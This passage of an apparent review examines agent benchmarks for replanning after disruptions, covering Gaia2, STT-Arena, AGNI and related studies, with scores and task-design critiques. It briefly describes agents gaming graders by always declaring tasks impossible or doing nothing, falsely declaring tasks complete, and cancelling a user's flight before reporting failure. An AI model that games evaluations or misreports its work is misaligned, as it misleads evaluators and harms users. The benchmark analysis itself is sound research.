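Instant mode does not explain why the other 65.6 percent of attempts failed. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026), a review of evaluation methods, offers a possible explanation, attributing weak temporal reasoning to models' lack of "a coherent clock". This is plausible, but Gaia2 agents can call a tool to read the time, so a model without an internal sense of time could still manage if it called the tool.

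The harness's limit of one tool call per step may explain some of these failures. Froger and colleagues found that parallel calls made little difference, but they ran that test with the normal clock and without GPT-5 (high). Parallel calls might still help a model once its slowness no longer matters.

Other failures may have little to do with time. Even in instant mode, an agent fails the run if it messages the wrong colleague, reacts to a distractor event or sends an extra message. The scores don't show how common each cause is. Removing the delay therefore shows how much an agent loses by being slow, but not whether it could replace a plan that had stopped working.

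### How the mix of tasks decides the winner

When agents that are strong in one ability are weak in another, their ranking depends on how many of a benchmark's tasks test each ability. For example, a fast but rigid agent might solve 90 percent of tasks with a tight deadline but only 10 percent of tasks in which the plan breaks, while a slow but flexible agent might do the reverse. The table gives the scores of these two invented agents on two benchmarks of 100 tasks each.

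| Agent | 90 deadline tasks, 10 broken plans | 10 deadline tasks, 90 broken plans |
|---|---|---|
| Fast and rigid | 82 | 18 |
| Slow and flexible | 18 | 82 |

The fast agent solves 82 tasks on the first benchmark (81 deadline tasks and one broken-plan task) but only 18 on the second (nine of each). It therefore looks excellent on the first and nearly useless on the second, even though the agents are the same on both.

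In general, if deadline tasks make up a share *w* of the benchmark, and an agent solves a share *D* of those and a share *B* of the others, its score is

*S* = *wD* + (1 − *w*)*B*.

The two invented agents tie when *w* is one half, but real models can tie at a different value. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 7.3 percent on Gaia2's Time split and 17.5 percent on Adaptability, compared with 0.0 and 40.4 percent for GPT-5 (high). In a benchmark made up of only these two splits, Gemini 2.5 Pro would lead only if Time scenarios made up more than about 76 percent of the total.

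Every task in STT-Arena contains a disruption, and the benchmark does not penalize slow thinking, so it favours slow, flexible agents just as a suite of deadlines favours fast, rigid ones. Separate scores for speed and flexibility would be more useful than one average, because users could weight them by the kind of work they need done. For example, speed matters more for buying tickets before a sale closes than for reorganizing next week's deliveries.

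### A good plan that comes too late

The best defence of the older suites is that a new plan is of little use if it arrives after the deadline. An agent may reason well and find the connection through Copenhagen, but if the sale has already closed, the user still has no ticket. In their comparison table, Hui and colleagues list all three older suites as having realistic time and STT-Arena as lacking it.

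The planning agent's score in the gym fell sharply under time pressure, a weakness that a test without a clock can miss. If the games had paused while the agent planned, its score would probably have stayed near the 0.92 it reached with the longest steps.

A test that doesn't time the agent can also mislead developers. Hui and colleagues found that extended reasoning clearly helped three of the four models they compared on STT-Arena. In Gaia2, more reasoning also raised GPT-5's Adaptability score but lowered its Time score. A developer who looked only at the replanning scores would have good reason to let the agent think longer, without seeing that this can hurt its timing.

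An agent also needs speed to replan well when the environment keeps changing, because a new plan may be out of date by the time it is ready. If plan-breaking changes occur at random, on average once every ten minutes, an agent that needs *r* minutes to replan has an *e*^(−*r*/10) chance of finishing before the next one. That chance is about 90 percent for an agent that takes one minute and about 37 percent for one that takes ten. If a change comes first, the agent has to start again.

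The lack of a time limit in a test matters more when the real deadline is short. An agent can safely spend ten minutes finding a new route for a delivery due next week, so timing the test would add very little. But if a ticket sale closes in five minutes, an untimed test could give full marks to an agent that is too slow to buy a ticket.

Neither Gaia2 nor STT-Arena tests whether an agent can replan after an unannounced change while time is running out. In Gaia2, the agent's thinking time counts against deadlines, but the prompts announce the changes that require a new plan. STT-Arena breaks plans without warning but doesn't limit thinking time. An agent could do well on both and still fail when, for example, a flight becomes unavailable five minutes before a sale ends.

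## How does STT-Arena test replanning after a sudden change?

STT-Arena (Spatio-Temporal Tool-Use Arena) is a set of 227 tasks, each containing an unannounced disruption that should ruin the agent's original plan. In 197 of the tasks, the agent can still reach the user's goal another way. In the other 30, it can't and should say so.

### The parts of a task

Each task takes place in a small simulated business, such as a company that delivers medicines. The environment is a Python program that stores the company's records and provides tools for reading and changing them. One tool might look up a clinic's opening hours, and another might assign a shipment to a vehicle. Hui and colleagues used the language model Qwen3.5-397B to write these programs from requests in three existing datasets of tool-use tasks. They kept only requests that depend on stored records and could plausibly run into a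 conflict in time or place.

The trigger is the code that causes the disruption. It has a condition, such as "the vehicle has already left", and an effect, such as a new closing time for the clinic. The published rules for writing triggers place this code inside one of the lookup tools. When the agent calls that tool and the condition is true, the code changes the records. Some triggers fire only once, while others keep applying until the agent takes certain recovery steps. The rules forbid artificial error messages, so the agent has to notice the change in ordinary results.

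STT-Arena is therefore synchronous, because a disruption happens only if the agent calls the tool containing its trigger. The disruptions represent outside events, which in reality wouldn't depend on the agent's tool calls. An airline, for example, can cancel a flight when nobody is looking at the timetable.

The user's request gives the names, dates and places the agent needs, with no hint that anything will go wrong. Qwen3.5-397B then plays the user. It follows a profile of preferences and facts, and reveals some of them only if the agent asks. The simulated user accepts reasonable alternatives in solvable tasks but insists on the original terms in impossible ones.

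A program grades solvable tasks against a checklist of yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the clinic received the goods before the deadline. Qwen3.5-397B grades impossible tasks from the record of the run, and passes the agent only if the agent recognized that it couldn't properly meet the request and told the user.

Agents have up to 50 turns, with one tool call in each. Their instructions include advice to look things up before changing anything, which is a useful hint when the environment may change.

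### Nine conflicts and four levels

Hui and colleagues sort the disruptions into nine types, three involving time, three involving place and three involving both.

| Involves | Conflict type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Window expiry | A hotel booking times out while the agent is still planning |
| Time | Priority reorder | An airline moves a flight earlier, so the transfers no longer fit |
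| Time | Quota reset | Cheap promotional tickets expire at midnight |
| Place | Site mismatch | A reserved vehicle is now at another depot |
| Place | Dependency block | A warehouse lockdown stops every later dispatch |
| Place | Route restriction | New customs rules close a cross-border route |
| Both | Resource shift | High demand draws cars away from residential areas |
| Both | Failure cascade | An outage at a hub disrupts stock in regional warehouses |
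| Both | Handoff failure | A medical sample misses its handover because a clock has drifted |

The tasks also have four levels of difficulty. In the 71 easy tasks, the agent can see the problem at once and needs at most one corrective action. The 67 medium tasks require a new plan of two or three steps. In the 59 hard tasks, one failure can lead to others, and the agent may have to rebuild the whole plan and find problems that no tool reports. The 30 impossible tasks have no valid solution after the disruption.

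Nearly a third of the tasks are easy and require little more than a simple substitution, such as picking a different hotel. Building a new plan with several steps, which Hui and colleagues say older suites neglect, matters mainly in the 126 medium and hard tasks.

Models did fairly well on window expiry, site mismatch and resource shift, but badly on priority reorder, route restriction, failure cascade and handoff failure. Hui and colleagues conclude that combining time and place isn't difficult in itself, since resource shift combines them too, and that models struggle when one failure causes another. This is plausible, but each type has only 17 to 38 tasks, so one task changes a type's score by about three to six percentage points. The types also had different definitions at an earlier stage. For example, the code S2 means a legal or regulatory barrier in the instructions for selecting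 requests, but a dependency block in the final list.

### An insulin delivery with conflicting times

The published example is a medium task of the priority-reorder type. A user wants to send a batch of insulin from a distribution hub to a clinic. The insulin must arrive before 08:00 on 15 August and stay at or below 8°C. The expected plan has six steps: create the shipment, look up the clinic's hours, assign a refrigerated vehicle, plan the route, dispatch the vehicle and register the delivery.

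After the vehicle leaves, an emergency order shortens the clinic's hours. The agent should call off the first vehicle, mark the insulin as waiting for reassignment and check the new hours. It should then create a faster shipment, assign it to another vehicle, plan a direct route and deliver the insulin to the clinic before 10:00. If the agent asks, the simulated user can tell it which vehicle has the faster cooling unit.

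The checklist has five conditions: the shipment exists, it has a refrigerated vehicle, the route includes the clinic, the clinic receives the goods before 10:00, and the delivery complies with the new hours. The original plan would also have met the first three, so only the last two depend on the disruption.

The times in this example contradict each other. The user's deadline is 08:00. The clinic's new hours are 08:00 to noon, but the delivery window now ends at 10:00, and the stated reason is that the clinic "now closes at noon". In the user's profile, the clinic closes at 10:00.

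These contradictions affect what the task tests. Insulin that arrives before 08:00 meets either closing time, so the shorter hours don't break the original plan. If anything, the plan was faulty from the start, because the clinic doesn't open until 08:00.

Another problem is that an agent can follow the expected plan exactly and never trigger the disruption, so it could pass without replanning. The plan looks up the clinic's hours before dispatching the vehicle, but the disruption occurs only if the agent looks them up after dispatch, as a careful agent would if it checked them again.

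Hui and colleagues may have shortened or edited the example for print, and we can't tell from one faulty task how many of the 227 have similar problems. But the example shows why a benchmark of replanning needs a reliable check that each disruption works as intended.

### Does each trigger defeat the original plan?

If the old plan still works after the disruption, an agent can pass by ignoring the change. Hui and colleagues use two language-model agents to guard against this. A planning agent writes a series of tool calls that follows the expected plan, reaches the trigger and then observes the changed records. A checking agent reads the results. Together they check whether the trigger fires at the right moment, the records change as designed and the original plan then fails.

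However, the checking agent's published instructions cover only part of this. They require it to verify that the calls ran normally and that the trigger fired at the intended point, but not that the old plan had stopped working. The planning agent's instructions don't require it to complete a recovery either, so its run doesn't necessarily show that a good new plan can pass the checklist.

Another model then looked for contradictions among the request, the data, the disruption and the checklist. Finally, three people checked that each task's checklist was correct and matched the request, and that the disruption was plausible.

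A later paper, *DynaWeave* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), uses a more direct test. It describes a method for adding disruptions to existing tasks, and four of its authors also worked on STT-Arena. In its strictest check, the verifier must reject a solution to the original task and accept one adapted to the disruption. The insulin task as printed would probably fail this check, because a delivery made before 08:00 under the original plan seems to meet the new deadline as well.

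### The scores

Hui and colleagues tested 20 models besides their own, running each three times on every task. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an overall pass@1 of 35.39 percent. The overall score weights each level by its number of tasks. The table gives percentages for some of the models.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Impossible | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.8 | 31.3 | 23.7 | 52.2 | 35.4 |
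| GPT-5.4 | 39.9 | 29.9 | 24.3 | 52.2 | 34.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.6 | 30.4 | 21.5 | 52.2 | 33.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.2 | 29.9 | 19.8 | 58.9 | 32.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 36.6 | 27.9 | 15.8 | 63.3 | 32.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 35.2 | 23.4 | 15.3 | 41.1 | 27.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 19.7 | 13.4 | 7.3 | 6.7 | 12.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 5.1 |

Scores fell as the solvable tasks got harder, which suggests that the difficulty levels are meaningful. All the stronger models were more likely to correctly report that a task was impossible than to complete an easy task, which requires only one correction.

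The ranking of the top five models is uncertain because their scores are within about three points of each other. The published error margins cover only the variation between repeated runs of the same tasks. If we treat the 227 tasks as a sample of all the disruptions an agent might meet, a score of 35 percent has a standard error of two to three points.

The published table also seems to contain a copying error. GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B have identical scores, to two decimal places, on the easy, medium and hard tasks. The Qwen model's scores on the four difficulty levels average 14.4 percent, but its published overall score is 12.5 percent.

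Hui and colleagues tested how much the disruptions matter by removing the triggers, rewriting the checklists to match and running four models on these static versions. Each model did better without the disruptions, and their ranking changed substantially. A developer therefore couldn't safely use static scores to pick the best model for a changing environment. But the rewritten checklists can be easier or harder to pass than the originals, so the disruptions may not account for the whole difference.

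### More attempts, more reasoning and no user

Hui and colleagues measured pass@k for three models with up to eight attempts. Scores rose steadily with more attempts and then levelled off, and the best model still solved fewer than half of the tasks.

An agent with an independent 35 percent chance on every task would solve about 97 percent of them at least once in eight attempts. The actual result means that the best model solved many of the same tasks repeatedly and failed more than half of all tasks every time. Some of the tasks it always failed may be beyond current models, and others may be faulty. We can't tell which without showing that each task has a solution its checklist accepts.

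Extended reasoning helped the Claude, DeepSeek and GLM models but made almost no difference for Qwen. Hui and colleagues suggest that Qwen's ordinary mode already includes a detailed summary, which may provide some of the same benefit.

Removing the simulated user lowered every tested model's score. Hui and colleagues take this as a sign that models have a poor internal picture of what the user wants, and report that agents without a user often got stuck repeating failed steps. A simpler explanation for at least part of the drop is that an agent without a user has less information, because the user's profile contains facts that help with the recovery, such as which vehicle is faster. In the impossible tasks, the agent also has nobody to tell that the request can't be met.

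### How agents fail

Hui and colleagues compared successful and failed runs and identified three recurring failure patterns: acting on an outdated state, misreading the cause of a disruption and not checking the repair. They call the first "dominant" but don't report how often any of them occurs, so we can't tell whether different models fail in different ways.

In the published example of an agent acting on an outdated state, the agent has to start irrigating a field at 07:00. It assumes an irrigation schedule already exists, guesses its ID and gets a "not found" error. It then tries more than 20 other IDs instead of considering that it might need to create a schedule.

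The agent in this case is clearly too persistent, but nothing in the account changes during the run. The agent was wrong about the schedule from the beginning, so the case is closer to the false assumptions that Singh and colleagues study than to a plan that stops working after a sudden change.

In the example of a misread cause, an agent is booking a trip from Shanghai to Paris through Amsterdam when a new rule requires the passenger to have a transit visa. The booking tool rejects the passenger as "ineligible for this routing". The agent treats this as a formatting problem and retries with the passenger number in different formats. It then treats the rejection as a temporary fault with the seats. Finally, it tries a connection through Frankfurt, where the same visa rule applies.

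Hui and colleagues write that the agent should have found a route outside the visa zone, such as one through Istanbul or Doha. But the user had asked for a stop in Amsterdam. A careful agent would identify the visa rule and ask the user whether another stop was acceptable before dropping Amsterdam.

The unchecked repair is the clearest of the three cases. An agent has to deliver 500 doses of vaccine to a clinic by 15:00. A cooling failure puts the main warehouse's stock into quarantine, and the agent correctly turns to a backup warehouse, which has 320 doses. It sends them, sees that the dispatch succeeded and declares the task complete, even though the clinic is still 180 doses short and a third warehouse has 200.

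This agent noticed the disruption, understood it and found a usable alternative. It met two of the four conditions on the checklist, but its run still counts as a failure. If each stage had its own score, developers could see that this agent needs to check its final result against the order rather than get better at detecting disruptions.

### Credit for declaring a task impossible

An agent that told every STT-Arena user, without investigating, that the request was impossible would fail all the solvable tasks but could pass all 30 impossible ones. That would give it an overall score of 30/227, or 13.2 percent, which is higher than the published scores of GPT-5.4-mini, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Llama 3.1 8B. The judge might reject a declaration that the agent had made no effort to support, but the judge's instructions don't require the agent to investigate first.

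Other benchmarks have had the same weakness more severely. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes an agent that does nothing yet passes 38 percent of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer service benchmark. The correct outcome in those tasks was often to leave the database unchanged.

STT-Arena also doesn't instruct its judge to consider what the agent did before it recognized the problem. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed agents that cancelled a user's flight, found no suitable replacement and only then reported the failure. A run like this could pass under STT-Arena's rule for impossible tasks, even though it leaves the user without a flight.

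Liu and colleagues designed their benchmark to catch such cases. It has 263 pairs of tasks, and the tasks in each pair differ in one detail that determines whether the agent should act. An agent gets credit only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always refuses scores zero. For tasks that involve changing something, the grading also checks the record of tool calls for actions the agent should not have taken. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5 percent of the pairs right.

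Another solution is to report the two abilities separately. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) made 1,036 impossible tasks by removing essential tools from solvable ones. Human reviewers checked a sample and confirmed that about 95 percent were impossible. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest success rate on the original tasks, 59.6 percent, but wrongly went ahead with 54.6 percent of the impossible ones. GPT-5.5 solved 51.1 percent of the original tasks but went ahead with only 23.5 percent of the impossible ones.

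Hui and colleagues report separate scores for impossible tasks, but not how often agents gave up on tasks they could have solved. A high score on the impossible tasks could therefore come from good judgment or from a habit of giving up early.

The rules for ending a run may also shift scores in the opposite direction. An agent can talk to the user only through a chat tool, and its instructions allow only one final answer, "Task Completed". An agent that correctly finds a task impossible must report this through the chat tool, then either declare the task complete or continue until it runs out of turns. Some agents may keep trying because they can't end the run by reporting that the task is impossible.

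### STT-Agent-4B

Hui and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to handle disruptions, and called the result STT-Agent-4B. They first trained it to imitate 2,212 recorded runs, then used reinforcement learning on further tasks. Its overall score rose from 10.57 percent to 25.11 percent after imitation training and to 27.17 percent after reinforcement learning.

In the table below, the score for solvable tasks is the average of the scores on the easy, medium and hard levels, weighted by the number of tasks in each.

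| Model | Solvable | Impossible | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.8 | 52.2 | 35.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 27.4 | 63.3 | 32.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 25.2 | 41.1 | 27.3 |
| STT-Agent-4B | 21.5 | 64.4 | 27.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23.3 | 45.6 | 26.3 |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 10.7 | 10.0 | 10.6 |
| Always says "impossible" | 0.0 | 100.0 | 13.2 |

After training, the model passed about 38 more of the 227 tasks in an average round, including 16 impossible tasks. Impossible tasks make up 13 percent of the benchmark but accounted for about 43 percent of the improvement. The model's success rate on solvable tasks also doubled.

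STT-Agent-4B scored below all five closed models that Hui and colleagues tested, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and below three of the nine large open models. Their abstract's claim that it "outperforms frontier LLMs on STT-Arena" is therefore too broad. The description in their code repository, that it beats "many open-source frontier models", is accurate for the overall score. On solvable tasks alone, STT-Agent-4B is behind GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It leads DeepSeek V4 Pro overall only because it scored higher on the impossible tasks.

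Hui and colleagues had also used a language model to edit the three failure patterns out of the training runs. It rewrote each run so that the agent diagnosed the disruption before retrying, looked at the environment again after a change and checked the final result. They trained one model on the edited runs and another on the originals, both without reinforcement learning. The editing raised the overall score from 23.10 to 25.11 percent and cut the average number of tool calls from 32.7 to 15.3.

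Nearly all of that gain in score came from the impossible tasks, where the success rate rose from 47.0 to 61.1 percent. On solvable tasks, the average rose only from 19.5 to 19.6 percent. The editing made the agent much more efficient and better at reporting when a task is impossible, but there is little evidence that it helped the agent find a new plan.

STT-Agent-4B also had an advantage over the other models because its training tasks came from the same automated process as the benchmark, with the same conflict types and the same model writing them. It may have learned how these tasks tend to go wrong as well as how to cope with disruptions in general.

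Yang and colleagues tested whether such training carries over to other benchmarks by training small Qwen3.5 models on 2,095 runs with disruptions. The four-billion-parameter model's completion rate on CostBench, a travel-planning benchmark, rose from 72.4 to 90.8 percent. On Gaia2's Adaptability split, the same model scored zero before and after training, and a nine-billion-parameter model rose only from 0.0 to 2.1 percent. The training seems to help with some kinds of change much more than others, although these small models also struggle with Gaia2's ordinary tasks.

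### Stated limits and newer models

Hui and colleagues acknowledge that 227 tasks and nine conflict types may not cover everything that goes wrong in real use. They also note that their simulated user is passive and less varied than real people, and that they haven't tested their training method thoroughly on larger models.

They are also concerned about their heavy reliance on Qwen3.5-397B, which wrote the environments and disruptions, edited the training runs, played the user and judged the impossible tasks. Its habits could make some kinds of conflict more common in the benchmark than in reality. It shows no obvious sign of favouring itself, since it scored 28.8 percent overall, behind DeepSeek V3.2 and all the closed models. But comparing models can't reveal a mistake that affects all of them, such as a checklist that rejects every sensible recovery.

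No one appears to have published STT-Arena scores for newer models, so the 35 percent record is weak evidence of what the best agents can do now. Some of the models tested on STT-Arena also have recent Gaia2 scores. Yang and colleagues report that GLM-5.1 solved 56.9 percent of Gaia2's Adaptability scenarios, where the user has announced the possible change, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 45.9 percent. On STT-Arena's solvable tasks, where the change comes without warning, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more, 30.3 percent to GLM-5.1's 25.2 percent. The reversal fits the idea that announced and unannounced changes test partly different skills, but the benchmarks also differ in tasks, harnesses and grading.

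## How can a test tell failure to adapt from failure at the task itself?

An agent that fails a changed task may have been unable to cope with the change, or unable to do the task even without it. Suppose two agents each book 40 of 100 trips after an airline cancels the obvious route. Without the cancellation, the first would have booked 45 and the second 90, so the same score reflects a loss of 5 trips for the first agent and 50 for the second.

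Researchers can separate the two kinds of failure by testing the same agent on two versions of a task that have the same goal and grading and differ only in whether the environment changes. STT-Arena's comparison with static tasks doesn't isolate the effect of the change, because its checklists changed too. By contrast, *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) compared agents on identical questions with and without a disabled function.

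The two sets of tasks also have to match. In Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025), five models averaged 26.3 percent on terminal tasks when they started fresh, and 11.2 percent when they took over from a weaker model's failed run. But Letta kept only runs in which the weaker model had failed, so the recovery tasks were probably harder than average, which may explain some of the drop.

### How AGNI builds a pair

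AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), a method Singh and colleagues published in September 2026, turns existing tasks into matched pairs. The tasks take place in a terminal, a text window where the agent types commands to run programs and manage files. Each task has an instruction, a software environment and a grading script, and AGNI changes only the environment.

In the read-only folder example, a task asks for a file in a folder called /workspace, and the usual solution is a command that writes the file there. After AGNI makes the folder read-only, that command fails. An agent that adapts finds out why, restores write access and saves the file. One that keeps repeating the command fails the changed task even though it can solve the original.

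The method begins with successful runs because a change matters only if the agent's solution depends on what changed. GPT-5.5 attempts the original task eight times, then reads the runs and lists the assumptions behind them. These can be about what the agent expects to find, which tools it can use, what it has permission to do, or how commands behave. GPT-5.5 then proposes changes that would make an assumption false, builds the changed environment and writes a new reference solution for it.

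A pair has to pass six checks:

1. GPT-5.5 solves the original task at least once in eight attempts.
2. The new reference solution passes in the changed environment, so the task is still possible.
3. The original reference solution fails there, so the change matters.
4. GPT-5.5 solves the changed task at least once in eight fresh attempts, with no hint about the change.
5. Its successful runs in the two environments differ in the way the change should cause.
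6. Every successful run on the changed task contains a genuine adaptation, and no run tries to cheat the grader.

The first four checks depend on running the solutions and grading the results. For the last two, GPT-5.5 reads transcripts and judges what happened.

Every changed task in AGNI has a solution, so an agent never loses points for continuing to try. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) instead pairs each feasible task with a version that the agent shouldn't complete as stated, for example because a prerequisite is missing.

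Some of AGNI's changes cause an obvious error, while others produce no error message. In one task, the agent has to count the log file lines that contain the words ERROR, WARNING and INFO. AGNI saves the files in a different text encoding, so the usual search command returns a count of zero. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini treated the zeros as suspicious, inspected the raw bytes, decoded the files and counted correctly. In another, GPT-5.5 also treated the zeros as suspicious, but it repeated the search and reported them anyway.

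The assumptions come from GPT-5.5's runs, so other models might have avoided the changes by working differently, but they rarely did. When Singh and colleagues tested seven models, 90.7 to 99.0 percent of runs on changed tasks used the altered component, depending on the model and the set of tasks. At most 2.7 percent of successful runs avoided it.

### Three measures

Singh and colleagues compare an agent's pass@1 on three versions of each task. *P*_base is its score on the original and *P*_novel its score on the changed version. *P*_disc is its score on a "disclosed" version, which has the same changed environment but includes a note describing the change. From these they calculate:

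- the adaptation gap, Δ_adapt = *P*_base − *P*_novel
- the disclosure gain, Δ_disc = *P*_disc − *P*_novel
- the recovery fraction, *ρ*_rec = Δ_disc / Δ_adapt

For example, an agent might solve 90 percent of the original tasks, 60 percent of the changed tasks when it isn't told about the change, and 81 percent when it is. Its adaptation gap is 30 points and its disclosure gain is 21 points, so knowing about the change recovers 70 percent of the loss.

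An agent that fails every original task has a gap of zero, so a small gap doesn't always mean that an agent adapts well. On one of the three test sets, Kimi-2.6 and Mistral-Large-3 had similar gaps of 12.4 and 14.3 points. But Kimi-2.6 lost about a sixth of its successes, falling from 73.8 to 61.4 percent, while Mistral-Large-3 lost two thirds, falling from 21.1 to 6.9 percent. Singh and colleagues therefore recommend reading the gap together with both scores.

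### Seven models on 345 pairs

The first of the three test sets, ET-eval, has 140 pairs from Endless Terminals, a collection of generated tasks. The other two have 118 pairs from TB-Lite and 87 from Terminal-Bench 2 (TB-2). Each model attempted each task five times, with at most 32 turns per attempt. The table gives pass@1 on ET-eval in percent and the gaps on all three sets in percentage points.

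| Model | ET-eval: original | ET-eval: changed | ET-eval gap | TB-Lite gap | TB-2 gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 | 74.5 | 22.5 | 21.5 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 | 61.9 | 32.6 | 25.5 | 29.3 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 | 74.7 | 18.0 | 25.3 | 12.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 | 74.2 | 15.1 | 20.8 | 12.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 | 29.4 | 49.2 | 35.1 | 14.7 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 | 35.5 | 36.4 | 31.7 | 23.4 |
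| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 | 23.6 | 40.9 | 22.1 | 14.3 |
| Average | 84.1 | 53.4 | 30.7 | 26.0 | 16.5 |

Every model did worse on the changed tasks in every set. The average gap is smaller on TB-Lite than on ET-eval, but the average score on the original tasks is also lower, at 63.6 percent compared with 84.1 percent. The changes reduced the models' successes by 37 percent on ET-eval, 41 percent on TB-Lite and 29 percent on TB-2.

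A model's score on ordinary tasks can be a poor guide to how well it adapts. On ET-eval, GPT-5.4-mini scored slightly higher than Kimi-2.6 on the original tasks (94.5 to 92.7 percent) but much lower on the changed ones (61.9 to 74.7 percent). The ranking reversed in the same way on TB-2.

How Singh and colleagues selected the pairs may have affected GPT-5.4-mini's result. They used its scores and a weaker model's to sort candidate pairs by difficulty and by how much the change lowered the score, then drew pairs from each group, so the size of its gap depends partly on the mix they chose. This problem doesn't affect a second reversal, in which GPT-OSS-120B beat Grok-4.20 on ET-eval's original tasks but lost to it on the changed ones.

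GPT-5.5's results are also hard to compare with the others, because the same version of the model built and filtered the tasks. The changes target its own assumptions, which may make them harder for GPT-5.5 than for a model that makes different assumptions. But GPT-5.5 had already solved every changed task at least once, which other models may not have done. Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash roughly matched it on ET-eval's changed tasks, and they might have beaten it on tasks filtered by another model.

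The models also ran with different amounts of reasoning. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini used high reasoning effort, while Grok-4.20 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash ran without extended reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Flash still had the smallest gap on ET-eval, so a model can adapt fairly well without extended reasoning.

### Telling the agent what has changed

In the disclosed version, the note describes what is unusual about the environment but not how to work around it. For the locked folder, it would explain that /workspace is read-only, without mentioning that the agent can restore write access.

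On ET-eval, disclosing the changes in a note recovered 71.7 percent of the gap on average, and between 59.2 and 82.1 percent for individual models. Once the models knew what was different, they could cope with many of the changes they had failed on before. The remaining 28.3 percent of the average gap comes from tasks that stayed harder even with the note.

An agent that reads the note can make a suitable plan from the start, so it never has to notice a failure, find the cause or give up a plan it has begun. The recovery fraction combines the effects of all three difficulties, so we can't conclude from it that the agents simply failed to notice the changes.

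Agents can also come across useful information without acting on it. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions in the environments of three benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, the agents came across the solution in 79 to 81 percent of runs but opened or used it in 37 to 50 percent. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, the description of a command that returns the full solution appeared in 97.5 percent of GPT-OSS-120B's runs, but the model called the command in 0.5 percent.

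Engländer and colleagues had another model read the agents' reasoning, and it found no case where an agent avoided the solution as a possible trap. Usually the reasoning didn't mention the solution at all. When they put the solution in the prompt instead, the agents used it and solved far more tasks, much as disclosure helps in AGNI. But an agent can ignore a planted solution and still finish the task in its own way, which isn't possible when a locked folder stops it from saving its file.

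### Where the runs go wrong

To find out where adaptation breaks down, Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 read the runs on ET-eval's changed tasks turn by turn and mark which stages each agent reached:

- Observed: the terminal displays evidence of the change.
- Recognized: the agent treats that evidence as unexpected.
- Diagnosed: the agent identifies the changed condition well enough to respond to it.
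- Revised: a different method gets the agent past the obstacle.
- Solved: the agent completes the original task.

GPT-5.5 recognized the change in 80.6 percent of runs and Grok-4.20 in 80.0 percent. GPT-5.5 also diagnosed the change in 78.5 percent of runs and revised its strategy in 77.5 percent, while Grok-4.20 did so in only 55.3 and 47.1 percent. Most of Grok-4.20's decline between recognition and revision therefore came from failing to work out what was wrong.

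Agents that adapted poorly often repeated a method that had already failed. Grok-4.20 did so in 40.7 percent of runs, compared with 9.8 percent for GPT-5.5. Others stopped too soon. Mistral-Large-3 declared the task finished right after a failed or partly successful step in 31 percent of its runs. The models that adapted best took 1.4 to 2.2 more turns on the changed tasks than on the originals, while the weakest took less than one extra turn.

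The next table compares each model's success rate on the original tasks with its success rate in runs where it got past the obstacle, with and without a diagnosis. All figures are percentages for ET-eval.

| Model | Original tasks | Changed tasks, revised after diagnosis | Changed tasks, revised without diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 | 96 | 68 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 | 87 | 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 | 86 | 70 |
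| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 | 86 | 59 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 | 64 | 22 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 | 64 | 20 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 | 57 | 16 |

In runs where a model diagnosed the change and revised its strategy, its success rate came within 1 to 15 points of its rate on the original tasks. Grok-4.20, for example, succeeded in 64 percent of these runs, compared with 71.9 percent on the originals. Most of its remaining failures may be failures at the task itself, which it would have made even without the change. The comparison isn't exact, because the runs that got this far probably include more of the easier tasks.

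It's less certain that diagnosis itself makes the difference. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a label based on a finished transcript can't distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely happens alongside it. Some changes might be both hard to diagnose and hard to work around, so runs without a diagnosis would fail more often even if diagnosis didn't help. The stage labels also come from a language model that was given the change and the run's pass or fail result, although it was instructed not to infer the stages from them.

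Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to test such explanations by freezing a run partway through, changing only the history the agent sees, and letting the run continue. In the log-file task, for example, researchers could stop GPT-5.5 just after it gets the zeros and add a sentence about the encoding to only one of two copies of the run. If only the copy with the added sentence succeeded, over repeated trials, the missing diagnosis would be a cause of the failure.

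Such an experiment works only if the restored environment behaves like the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp checked this with 24 saved states of an environment in which tools fail at random. With a failure rate of 5 percent, 9 of the restored copies behaved differently from the original run. With a rate of 20 percent, 20 did. The saved states had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Once they saved that too, all 24 copies matched.

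### Does more reasoning help?

Singh and colleagues also ran three models on ET-eval at different levels of reasoning effort.

| Model | Changed tasks: low | Medium | High | Gap: low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 41.5 | 53.8 | 61.9 | 44.0 | 37.6 | 32.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 22.2 | 29.4 | 35.3 | 52.8 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
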